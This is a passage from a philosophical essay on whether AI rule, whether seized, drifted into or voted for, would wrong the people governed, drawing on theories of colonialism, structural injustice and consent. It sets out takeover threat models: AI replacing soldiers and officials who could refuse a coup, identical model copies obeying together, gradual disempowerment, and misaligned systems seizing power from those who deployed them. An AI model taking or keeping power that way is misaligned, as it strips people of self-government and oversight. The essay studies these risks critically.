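
AI systems that seized power in the contented country would fail Ypi's standard in both ways, because the residents never agreed to the arrangement and can't change its rules. If the residents had built the AI themselves and put it in charge by an ordinary law, no outsider would have imposed it on them, but they and their descendants would still live under rules they had no part in making.

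Under AI rule, it is less clear who the other party to the association would be. Colonialism, for Ypi, is something one political community does to another, and the two could have negotiated as equals. An AI is not a people with whom the residents might have formed a fair union. Ypi also wants members to make the rules as equals, and the residents are equal to one another only in having no part in making them. AI rule could therefore belong to the wider family of wrongs in which she places colonialism and apartheid, without being colonial itself.

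### Whether persons or peoples are wronged

Ypi sometimes writes as if the victims of colonialism were individuals and sometimes as if they were whole communities. Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), argues that neither version works. In her test case, Sweden takes over Canada without violence, governs it justly and gives Canadians an equal right to take part in decisions. Many people feel this would still wrong someone.

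If Swedish rule wrongs each Canadian because nobody may govern a person without her consent, then almost every government commits the same wrong, since most Swedes never consented to Swedish rule either. A weaker requirement, that a government respect what each person wants, would still put Sweden in the wrong if a handful of Swedes were anarchists. Requiring that everyone have equal power to change the law would condemn every existing democracy, since an American president, for example, has far more of that power than an ordinary citizen.

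If the takeover instead wrongs Canada itself, a tyrannical state could make the same complaint about a takeover that its subjects welcomed. Valentini rejects this because she thinks a group has moral standing only to the extent that it serves the legitimate interests of individuals.

Valentini concludes that a peaceful takeover either involves no distinct wrong or involves one only when the community taken over was already reasonably just. If there is a wrong, it may be a kind of disrespect. A tourist who tips a waiter in cash in Japan, or jumps a queue in Britain, breaks a rule that people there accept, and so treats them disrespectfully by local standards. A country's collective decision-making procedures are accepted rules too, and an outsider who overrides them disrespects the individuals who live by them. Valentini thinks many colonised societies, like the empires that conquered them,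 were probably not just enough for this to apply. She condemns real colonialism for its violence, racism and exploitation, but doubts that it also involved this further wrong.

On this view, AI systems that seized power in a decent democracy could commit a wrong that Valentini doubts most empires committed, because such a democracy is probably sufficiently just. But if parliament gave AI systems one power after another, following the country's constitution at every step, nobody would have broken an accepted rule, and the residents would have no complaint of disrespect.

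### Taking over a shared decision

Van Wietmarschen (2018) argues in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* that the choice between persons and peoples may be a false one. Massimo Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, thinks colonialism wrongs both. If a couple disagree about how to bring up their children and an outsider forces them to follow the husband's plan, the husband gets his way but still has a complaint, because he wanted the two of them to decide. The outsider wrongs the family, and Renzo thinks we can reduce that wrong to the wrong its members suffer. An empire wrongs a people in a similar way when it makes their decisions for them.

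On this account, only people committed to deciding together can suffer the wrong. A French citizen without that commitment would not suffer it if another country colonised France. Likewise, residents of the contented country who had never cared about deciding anything with their neighbours would have no complaint of this kind, though their neighbours might.

Renzo argues that people under a dictator still have something to lose, even though they already have no say. If one hypnotist controls a man and a stronger one takes over, the second also wrongs him, because the man still has an interest in running his own life and could do so if both left him alone. By this reasoning, AI systems that overthrew a dictator and ruled in his place would wrong his former subjects, even if they governed far better.

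Renzo also uses hypnosis to distinguish colonialism from annexation. A hypnotised man acts on someone else's decisions, whereas a man in a coma can't act at all. Annexation is like the coma, because it absorbs a community into another one and leaves it unable to act as a group. Colonialism is like hypnosis, because the community still acts, but on decisions that are not its own. A colony usually keeps working institutions, and its people still obey laws and pay taxes. In the princely states of British India, for example, hereditary kings went on ruling, though Britain had the final say.

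The contented country is much more like the colony. Its parliament meets and its people pay their taxes, but the decisions come from elsewhere. If the AI systems abolished parliament and dealt with each resident separately, the country would be closer to the coma.

An empire also claims a right to rule, and under the law that governs a colony, the colony has no right to demand that the empire stop. A country would still have that right against someone who controlled its government by bribing ministers or rigging elections, so he would not be a coloniser in Renzo's sense. AI systems with constitutional authority over the budget would resemble the empire, while systems that quietly influenced ministers would resemble the briber.

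The comparison is weaker if the residents built the AI. Renzo holds that a colony's decisions come from another political community, whereas the decisions of a country under a local tyrant still come from inside it. An AI the residents built fits neither case, because it is neither a foreign people nor one of the residents. Renzo mentions in passing a man who accidentally gets drunk. The man is as unable to choose for himself as he would be under hypnosis, but nobody has usurped his decisions. A country that came to depend on AI without anyone planning it would be in much the same state.

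A home-built AI ruler could still wrongfully deprive people of self-government without doing it the way empires did. Renzo is looking for a wrong that sets colonialism apart even from annexation, which is also wrong.

France also tried to change what its subjects wanted. In the late nineteenth century, it gave full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who became Christians and adopted French values and customs. Renzo argues that their political contributions didn't express their own will, because France had shaped their values through coercion and abuse. Similarly, if an AI had taught the residents since childhood, their answers when it consulted them might reflect its views. All schools shape children's values, though, so the parallel holds only if the AI's teaching overrode the residents' judgement as French policy did. The equal-welfare case excludes this by stipulating that the residents'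 contentment is their own.

### A just annexation

Stilz doubts that giving people votes is enough to make foreign rule acceptable. She imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya and governed it justly, with equal democratic rights for everyone. Even if France had first held a referendum across both countries, the proposal could have won about 92 per cent of the vote with every Libyan against it, because only 6 million of the combined 72 million people were Libyan. Stilz thinks the annexation would still be wrong, because Libya had no separate say.

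Real empires sometimes extended votes in this way. Ireland elected members of the British parliament from 1801 until it became independent in 1922, and France gave adult Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s, but people in both countries still fought for independence. Stilz attributes this to their interest in making their own institutions. Each person has this interest, but a large number of people must share it to justify redrawing a border.

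Someone without that interest loses nothing. Albert Einstein reportedly said that his allegiance to his state was a business matter, rather like dealing with a life insurance company. Stilz accepts that being ruled by an equally just colonial power would have made no difference to him. If most residents of the contented country felt as Einstein did, they would have a much weaker complaint. Stilz expects most people would protest strongly if a benevolent power annexed them, but acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

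Her Libyans can vote in the larger country that replaces their own, whereas the contented residents lose their votes but keep their country. An empire can therefore remedy the wrong of its rule by giving its subjects real power over the laws. A group of American planters overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, but racial discrimination gradually lessened, and 93 per cent of voters later approved statehood. Stilz thinks that such widespread support removes the case for restoring independence. Ypi takes a similar view of Guadeloupe and Martinique, former colonies whose people are now French citizens with full political rights. An irremovable AI can't use this remedy, because residents with real power over the laws could remove it.

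### Rulers who think their subjects incapable

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that the fundamental wrong lay in the colonisers' attitude, and that this wrong facilitated the others. Colonisers regarded the people they ruled as unable to manage their own affairs, and in effect gave them the status of children or mentally incompetent adults. A critical reply, *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, points out that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo were instead asking what is wrong with colonialism in itself.

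AI rule need not imply that one race is inferior to another, but the case for it can still rest on a belief that people are incapable of governing themselves, as Adelstein's partly does. Colonisers' belief in their subjects' incapacity was false and served their own interests, whereas it may be true that an advanced AI would govern better than people do. But people can be capable of governing themselves even if an AI would do it better. In the equal-welfare case, the residents fare just as well governing themselves as they would under the AI, so anyone who thought they needed a guardian would be mistaken. This complaint would not arise if power drifted to AI systems without anyone believing that people were incapable of governing themselves.

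### The missing home country

Empires usually enriched someone, but an AI might have no home country to send the profits to. Ypi, Stilz and Renzo all think a colonial power could wrong its subjects without exploiting them, so on their views this difference doesn't rule out a similar wrong under AI rule. Renzo thinks it matters more whether an outsider's will has replaced the subjects' own.

In some countries, rule by AI might resemble colonial rule. European trading companies once exercised authority in India that their governments had delegated to them. A country that rented its governing AI from a foreign company, and could neither change the system nor do without it, would have something close to a colonial ruler, even if the company never raised its prices.

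A country might end up there without any conquest. Ypi notes that some peoples made agreements with Europeans after coming to depend on goods the Europeans had introduced, such as alcohol, or guns that set off arms races between neighbouring tribes. Governments might adopt AI under similar pressure because their rivals had. Legal independence would not protect them much. Ypi cites some of France's former African colonies, which have their own territory and governments but have remained dependent on France in almost all economic and political matters. A parliament that kept its legal powers but couldn't draft a budget without a foreign AI supplier would be in a similar position.

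### How much the intuition can bear

Most of these writers expect their readers to agree already that colonialism is wrong, and try to explain why. Ypi asks readers to grant that something is wrong with it, and Renzo thinks that because many people believe it is distinctively wrong, we have a reason not to give up that belief. Even *The Case for Colonialism*, a much-criticised modern defence, accepts that colonial rule could return only with the consent of the colonised.

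Valentini suggests that people may be mistaken when they condemn benevolent empires. Real takeovers are likely to be violent and driven by greed, so it is sensible to condemn them all. People who have learned to do so will probably also condemn an imaginary takeover that harms no one. If so, they would object to Swedish rule over Canada whether or not it was wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that kindly colonial rule is wrong and that it isn't. If it is wrong, there is a 95 per cent chance that most people will feel that it is. If it isn't wrong, there is still an 85 per cent chance that they will feel this, because of what they know about real empires. Learning that most people do feel it should then raise her confidence only from 50 per cent to

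0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 per cent.

If history had much less influence, and the figure were 20 per cent instead of 85, her confidence should rise to about 83 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. Valentini's explanation also doesn't show that the judgement is false, since people can learn a true principle from terrible examples.

Renzo supports the judgement by comparing the kind coloniser with a kind slave-owner, who still wrongs his slaves. But people's views about kind slave-owners also come from a history of cruelty, so the comparison can't remove the doubt. Cases without a history of atrocity, such as Renzo's example of the couple and their children, are better tests. In another such case, Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even to appoint the candidate she preferred.

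Our judgements about these examples may still be influenced by experience of people overruling others badly. But the examples give some support to the idea that taking over other people's decisions can wrong them even when it turns out well. They don't show that the wrong is grave. A dean would probably be right to overrule a department that was about to hire a fraud.

The cruelty of actual empires is better evidence that a ruler's good intentions guarantee little. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities, saying he aimed to start bringing Africans into government. Renzo remarks that this hope, sincere or not, proved unrealistic. Colonial history is a strong reason to distrust similar promises about AI.

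The couple can also help test the case of gradual disempowerment. Suppose they slowly let an app settle every question about their children, until neither could remember how to decide. Many people would think the couple had lost something, but far fewer would think anyone had wronged them. Once we set aside the memory of real empires, the comparison with colonialism counts most against AI systems, or people using them, that take decisions away from a community that wants to make them. It gives much less support to the claim that a people who drifted into AI rule was wronged.

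## Whether there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer, or with consent

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could leave whole societies in the position of the couple who let an app make every decision about their children. Firms, officials and households would keep replacing human work and judgement with AI, and there would usually be a good reason for each replacement.

### How people could lose control without a coup

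The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions have also always needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep enough people alive, skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

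A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because someone needs her work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did almost all work more cheaply than people, most households would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

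States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in thinking that this need pushed governments to extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI police would be free of both constraints.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that killed everyone who believed in it would die out with them, which has limited how much damage ideologies can do. That limit would disappear if AI systems produced and spread most ideas among themselves.

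Losses in one area then make losses in the others more likely. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a basic income. People can pay their bills again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of more replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to continue until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they count that result as an existential catastrophe.

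Reasonable steps can lead to a loss of collective human control. Suppose a hundred towns can each save £3 million a year by letting an AI run their planning department. Each time a town does this, human control over planning weakens slightly everywhere, and each of the hundred towns would pay £100,000 a year to avoid that. A town that hands over planning is therefore £2.9 million a year better off, whatever the others do. But if they all do it, each saves £3 million a year and loses control it values at £10 million a year.

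*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* stresses that the AIs in this scenario could follow every instruction and never plot together. It also states an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues leave implicit, that people will increasingly let AIs act without supervision because anyone who insists on approving each decision will lose to competitors who don't. Without that assumption, AIs might take over most work while their owners stay in charge.

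### States that live on oil

No state has yet stopped needing its people, but some depend less on taxing them. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets most of its income from outside sources, such as oil sales, rather than from taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

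Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, apply the comparison to governments that would live on taxes from AI. They cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5 and α is 40 per cent, the limit is about 46 per cent of output. If α rises to 90 per cent, the limit falls below 10 per cent. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models to fill the gap, and want governments to adopt it while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The surcharge could pay for schools and pensions, but a government that relied on it for revenue would need its citizens' work as little as an oil state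 does.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but limited. Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live fairly comfortably with little say in government. Those two countries are better evidence that people can lose, or never gain, political influence without becoming poor.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The wider evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also doubts that taxes matter so much. It puts more weight on what people can do if the government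 ignores them, including refusing to work. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, so they can't show what would happen to a population whose refusal to work made no difference.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that people would resist more than scenarios of gradual loss of control suggest. He accepts that feedback between the economy, culture and the state matters, but objects that in these scenarios it only makes things worse, whereas in real societies people who see a threat also organise against it.

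English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to set people whose jobs depend on it against people who have lost work or autonomy. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ so much. Fear of superhuman AI might even change politics enough to stop anyone from building it, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

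Jedlička credits the gradual scenarios with bringing several parts of society into a debate that had been mostly about technology, and he concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment. He accepts that events might follow the scenarios for years before unrest interrupted them, and that people might lose control for good even if they lived peacefully alongside AI cleverer than they were. He also notes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues would add that future protesters might have even less effect, because AI surveillance could detect a protest before it started.

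The critique suggests that a smooth loss of control is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. It also changes the moral question, because a wrong without a wrongdoer is a serious possibility only where hardly anyone resists and nobody has to use force. If workers march to keep their jobs and a government uses AI to break up the march, the government is clearly the wrongdoer. Kulveit and colleagues' own example of a culture that flourishes while losing influence also involves wrongdoers. They point to Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now produce and share more art than ever but have a marginal place in modern states. Settlers and governments put them in that position, often by force.

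### Misfortune, injustice or neglect

Suppose the contented country came about gradually. Officials first let AI systems check tax returns, and forty years later the systems were writing the laws. Every step was legal and popular, and nobody intended the result.

One could call this a misfortune rather than a wrong. Small languages sometimes die because one family after another raises its children in a language that will get them jobs. The last speakers have lost something precious, but their neighbours did not wrong them by teaching their own children Spanish or Mandarin. If the residents of the contented country lost control in a way nobody could have foreseen, they too seem to have suffered a loss without being wronged.

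But a situation that begins without a wrong can come to involve one. Suppose a courier leaves a neighbour's parcel at the wrong house. The woman who takes it in has done nothing wrong, but she would wrong the neighbour if she refused to give it back. Likewise, if the residents ask for control of the budget and somebody who could restore it refuses, they have a complaint against that person, however innocently the arrangement began. So even if the misfortune view is right about how the residents lost power, it doesn't settle whether anyone may keep it from them.

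The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought there could be an injustice even if no individual had acted wrongly. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy can't find a flat she can afford near her work, so she spends her savings on a deposit for a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she faces homelessness. The people she deals with are mostly decent and follow the usual rules. Young thinks Sandy suffers a structural injustice, because ordinary social processes put large groups of people like her at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more power or opportunity.

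Young uses "domination" more broadly than Pettit does. For her, people are dominated if institutions prevent them from helping to determine the conditions in which they act. The residents of the contented country are dominated in this sense, even though they have everything they need. The rest of her definition fits them less well, because if AI rule left everyone equally powerless, no group of people would have gained power from it. It would fit a country where a few owners of AI companies kept their influence while everyone else lost theirs.

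According to Young, everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it by acting with others. The responsibility is forward-looking, so it doesn't imply blame for what has happened. People have more of it if they have more power over the process, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it or can organise more easily. The official who first let an AI check tax returns would not be guilty of ending self-government. But he and the voters who enjoyed the lower taxes ought to join others in making sure that people could still check the AI's work and overrule it.

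This advice is useful to people who still have some control, but it does little for the residents of the contented country, because people cannot be responsible for changing something they have no power to change. If the AI ruler really cannot be removed, Young's account still implies that the residents live under an injustice, but it no longer gives them the shared responsibility it was meant to create.

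Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that forward-looking responsibility can't replace blame forever. If people have a responsibility to act this year and don't, next year they are at fault for that failure. This suggests that the people who foresaw the loss of control and could have prevented it committed a wrong by neglect.

These people need not have formed an organised group. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that strangers can be responsible for failing to act together, or even for failing to organise themselves. If one passenger in an underground carriage attacks another and the rest could easily restrain him together, they can't excuse their inaction by saying they had never met. Similarly, the hundred towns could have agreed to keep human planners, even though no single town had enough reason to do so alone.

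But the danger has to be as clear as an attack in a railway carriage, and stopping it has to be feasible. Both conditions are hard to meet. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A country that limits its use of AI gives up some of the benefits and may fall behind countries that don't. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that controlling how everyone uses AI would take far more coordination than pausing its development. Timing is also a problem. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, which people came to depend on before they understood the harm to the climate. If the danger from AI becomes clear only when it is too late to prevent, there may never have been a time when anyone was at fault.

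A national government or a large AI company may have such an opportunity when a town council does not, because it can see more of what is happening and has more power to change it. Kulveit and colleagues published their warning in January 2025, so leaders of such organisations can't plausibly say that nobody raised the possibility. They could still say that they doubted it, but that excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates. They could also say that their rivals would have gone ahead anyway, but that is a good excuse only if they seriously tried to reach an agreement.

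Finding someone at fault does not establish a distinct wrong. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer wrongs her because he owed her a rescue. In the equal-welfare case, the officials who failed to preserve human control left no one worse off overall. They wronged the residents only if they owed them self-government itself, or protection from a master. The views based on domination, legitimacy and joint authorship give reasons to think they owed this, while an individualist would say that the officials took a reckless risk that turned out well.

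### Asking humanity first

The residents would have a different kind of complaint if someone had deliberately made the decision without asking them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to companies now making such a decision for everyone. He wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence and to keep AI as a tool under human control. He says that almost all of humanity has been left out of the discussion and that this is "deeply wrong". Because the choice may be irreversible, he thinks humanity as a whole should make it deliberately.

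Aguirre allows that people might one day choose to let machines rule, if they decided that machines would run the world better and were convinced that the machines would also treat them well. But he thinks people should first understand the technology deeply and hold "meaningful global inclusive discussion".

One could go further and claim, for two different reasons, that anyone who builds superintelligence without humanity's consent wrongs everyone. The first is that the builders put other people's lives at risk. If Anyone Builds It's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* responds to the argument that superintelligence might cure the dying. It replies that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure, or asked the families whether they agree. This is a strong objection to any dangerous project, but it doesn't apply to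 an AI that is certain to be safe.

The other reason is that the builders are giving up control that isn't theirs to give up. Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. He concludes that AI companies are taking part in the potential overthrow of governments, including their own, even if they don't mean to. A company that replaced a government with a perfectly safe AI would still have had no right to do so. This objection therefore applies even in the equal-welfare case, at least for people whose government had some right to rule.

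It is much harder to say what would count as humanity's consent. People can discuss a question at length and still be overruled. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be safe and "strong public buy-in". Strong public support would be much better than asking nobody, but it isn't everyone's consent. Unanimity among eight billion people is impossible, and about three in ten of them are children, so any workable procedure would let some people decide for others.

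### Giving up freedom for good

Suppose, though, that a population did agree unanimously to hand over power for ever. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot validly agree to sell themselves into slavery, and that the law should not enforce such a contract. He reasoned that we normally leave people to make their own choices out of respect for their freedom. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom, so respect for it can't be a reason to hold him to the bargain.

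The residents of the contented country are not slaves, since they keep their jobs, friends and religions. Mill also accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to limits on their freedom. But his argument against selling oneself into slavery applies quite well to the part of life they have given up. A people that votes for a ruler it can never remove uses its power over common affairs once and then loses it. If we respect the vote because people are entitled to run their own affairs, it is odd to treat it as a reason they may never do so again.

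Mill's argument doesn't show that the ruler does wrong by starting to govern. A patient who joins a drug trial consents to her first dose, so the doctor may give it to her. If she changes her mind a month later, the doctor has to stop, whatever form she signed. Similarly, residents who wanted the AI to govern them in January have no complaint about its rule that month. If they want to govern themselves again in June, their earlier consent no longer justifies the AI's rule.

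Mill did think a free nation might give someone absolute power for a limited time in an extreme emergency. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he says this is excusable only if the dictator uses the power to remove whatever prevents the nation from being free. An AI that rebuilt a ruined country's courts and electoral rolls and then stepped down might meet this condition, but the ruler of the contented country would not, because it never gives the power back.

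In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people can let someone else use its power but can't hand over its will on any terms. It may agree with what a ruler wants now, but it can't commit itself to agreeing with whatever he wants later. In his view, a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, because it no longer has a will of its own.

Rousseau's argument seems too strong as it stands, because people bind their future selves whenever they take out a mortgage, and countries do so whenever they sign a treaty. But a borrower can sell the house or pay off the loan, and a country can usually leave a treaty if it accepts the consequences. Neither has promised to do whatever the other party asks forever. The argument is much more convincing against a promise of unlimited obedience with no way out.

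Rousseau also imagined something close to a wise AI. He wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would require a superior intelligence that understood all human passions without feeling any of them. But this lawgiver would only propose laws, not rule. The people must adopt the laws themselves, and they can't give up this right even if they want to. Rousseau would have no objection in principle to an AI that drafted the budget and left the vote to the citizens.

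### People who voted no, and people not yet born

In practice no large population would be unanimous. If 90 per cent vote for the AI, the other 10 per cent lose their say because their neighbours were willing to give up their own. One reason the losers of an ordinary election accept the result is that they may win next time, but a vote for an irremovable ruler takes that reason away. Rousseau pointed out that majority rule must rest on an earlier agreement to be bound by majorities. Someone who agreed to let majorities decide tax rates and school holidays has not obviously agreed to let one of them abolish majority rule.

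Majorities sometimes make decisions that are meant to be permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and few Germans feel wronged by it. But that clause protects the power of later majorities to make decisions, which the referendum removes. A country could treat its dissenters more fairly by letting them leave, or by setting aside a region that would still govern itself. This would meet much of their complaint, provided there was a place worth moving to that AI did not also rule.

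Consent given by a vote would not cover people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Suppose everyone votes from the age of 18 and dies at 80, with equal numbers at every age, and 80 per cent of each voting age group chooses to hand control to an AI. After 24 years, the people who voted for the AI are a minority of adults. After 62 years they are all dead, and the AI rules a population that never agreed to it.

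Rousseau said that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson tried to work out how long one generation's decisions could fairly bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and he proposed that laws and constitutions should expire after that. James Madison replied that this would cause chaos, that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that people who don't object to old laws count as accepting them.

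Madison's last point is reasonable for laws that people can repeal. Americans could have elected a Congress to abolish the Post Office at any time in the past two centuries, so the fact that they haven't is some evidence that they accept the Post Office. Silence is much weaker evidence of acceptance when people can't remove their ruler, because they may just see no point in complaining.

Later generations may have a complaint about being ruled by AI, even if they can't complain that the people who voted for it harmed them. The difficulty with complaining about the vote comes from a puzzle in Derek Parfit's work. A change as large as AI rule would affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a century nobody alive would have existed if the vote had gone the other way. People alive then can't say that the vote made them worse off. Many people born into slavery also owed their existence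 to it, since their parents would never have met if traders had not captured and transported them, but their owners still wronged them. A person can complain about how someone treats her now without claiming that she would have been better off in another history.

### The referendum in the equal-welfare case

In the referendum variant, the people who voted for the irremovable AI have little to complain about as long as they still want it to rule. If they change their minds, then by Mill's argument they have a complaint even though they voted for it. Those who voted no have a complaint from the start, unless they had agreed that a majority could settle this question too. Their grandchildren have at least as good a complaint, because they had no vote.

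An individualist would reject all of these complaints, since everyone lives as well as they would have under self-government. But if being subject to an irremovable ruler wrongs people, the referendum removes that wrong only for some of them and only for a while. The country could improve on this by repeating the vote every twenty years, so that nearly everyone could agree or refuse. The later votes would count as consent only if a majority for "no" would end the AI's rule, in which case the AI would be removable.

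## Whether it matters that the ruler is a machine and not a few people

A people could also vote for seven human rulers it could never remove, and its grandchildren would have the same complaint about that vote. AI rule may therefore not be a new kind of wrong. If the irremovable AI and the seven rulers wrong the residents equally and for the same reasons, this is the old wrong of tyranny or oligarchy, and AI has only made it easier to commit. If one is worse, the difference must come from something about the ruler, because the residents fare equally well under both.

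### Rulers who need nobody

In March 1920, armed units occupied Berlin and put a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp in charge of Germany. The elected government fled. Workers went on a general strike, officials refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money for his troops. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the commanders refused, and the plot collapsed.

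David Hume explained in 1741 why rulers are vulnerable in this way. The governed always outnumber those who govern them, so even a despot depends on opinion. Hume thought that a ruler who may be able to drive his subjects like animals still has to persuade his guards.

Advanced AI could end this dependence, as Forethought argues, by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse.

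Replacing people with AI could also make an unlawful order more likely to succeed, even if each AI is as likely to refuse as the person it replaces. Suppose an order fails if any one of 100 officers refuses it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, they will probably all obey or all refuse, because they are the same system responding to the same order. If they do act alike, and the chance of refusal is still 5 per cent, the order succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

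Real officers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, and sometimes one refusal starts a mutiny. Identical copies of a model could also protect the public. If developers trained the model never to help anyone seize power, and nobody could tamper with it, every copy would refuse. But the few people who trained the model would then be the ones deciding whether it refused.

The seven could therefore succeed where Kapp failed, but their subjects would have the same complaint Germans had against him, that he had taken power nobody had given him.

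### Whether the seven would really be in charge

The committee depends on its AI systems instead of human helpers. A reader commenting on Forethought's report argued that people who seized power this way would have to trust AI with that power and couldn't easily use other humans to keep the AI in check. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, to take power for itself.

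The seven might also lose power without any betrayal. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who had once owned everything became figureheads. British monarchs still formally approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused to since 1708. If the seven always signed whatever the AI drafted, they might be in much the same position.

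By Lazar's test, the AI is the committee's tool only as long as the seven can effectively control it. They may not be able to control it if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at great speed and scale.

Suppose the AI makes 100,000 administrative decisions a day. If each of the seven read one decision a minute for eight hours, they would together read 3,360, or about 3 per cent. That wouldn't by itself make them figureheads, since a health minister doesn't read every prescription. The test is whether the changes they decide on happen. If they kept proposing to cut hospital spending and the AI talked them out of it every time, it would be hard to say whether they or the AI ruled.

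The comparison therefore has to assume that the seven actually direct their AI systems. In practice, rule by a few people through AI could turn into rule by AI without their subjects noticing.

### What people lose when no human rules

People can persuade human rulers, replace them or hold them responsible, which might be a reason to prefer the committee of seven. In the equal-welfare case, nobody can replace either ruler, but a ruler can still decide to step down. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state, expecting him to preserve the regime. But after Franco died in 1975, the new king supported reform, and Spain held free elections in 1977. The committee's subjects could hope that its members, or their successors, would support reform too.

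An AI might also be open to argument, and might follow one better than most dictators do. But people have centuries of experience with what makes human rulers give way, and none with what would make an AI ruler do so. The committee's subjects therefore have better reason than an AI's subjects to hope that their ruler will give up power, though their present position is no better.

An AI ruler may not be responsible for what it does in the way that human rulers are. In 1985 an Argentine court convicted five leaders of the country's former military junta. No court can try the seven while they rule, but their subjects can still blame them. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that resenting someone is a way of treating him as a person who owes us some regard. A woman who shouts at the committee's motorcade is demanding that regard from its members. If the AI isn't a moral agent, it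 can't owe her any regard, so it makes no sense for her to demand it.

That may make life under the AI lonelier or more frustrating, but it doesn't show that the AI wrongs its subjects more than the seven do. An AI that can't be responsible for anything can't wrong anyone, just as the talking volcano can't. Unless some person is to blame for the AI's rule, its subjects have fewer complaints than the committee's subjects, even if they have lost just as much.

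The AI's subjects, unlike the committee's, also belong to a species that has lost its influence over civilisation. Bales argues that keeping this influence has a practical benefit, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions. If AIs that didn't care took over those decisions, humanity would lose a safeguard against extinction. Unlike an AI, the committee's seven members would also need breathable air and edible crops themselves.

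This is a strong reason to fear an AI ruler more, but it doesn't apply in the equal-welfare case, where the AI governs well. There, it is hard to see what the millions outside the committee gain from being the same species as their rulers. If a father moves his family to another city without consulting them, his wife and children have no more say than if a landlord had evicted them, even though we could say that the family decided to move.

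Some people would still care whether the ruler is human. They might want humans to keep directing human history, just as someone who hates her country's dictator may be glad that he isn't a foreigner. They would have a real reason to regret AI rule, but it is less clear that anyone owes them a human ruler.

### What is worse about human rulers

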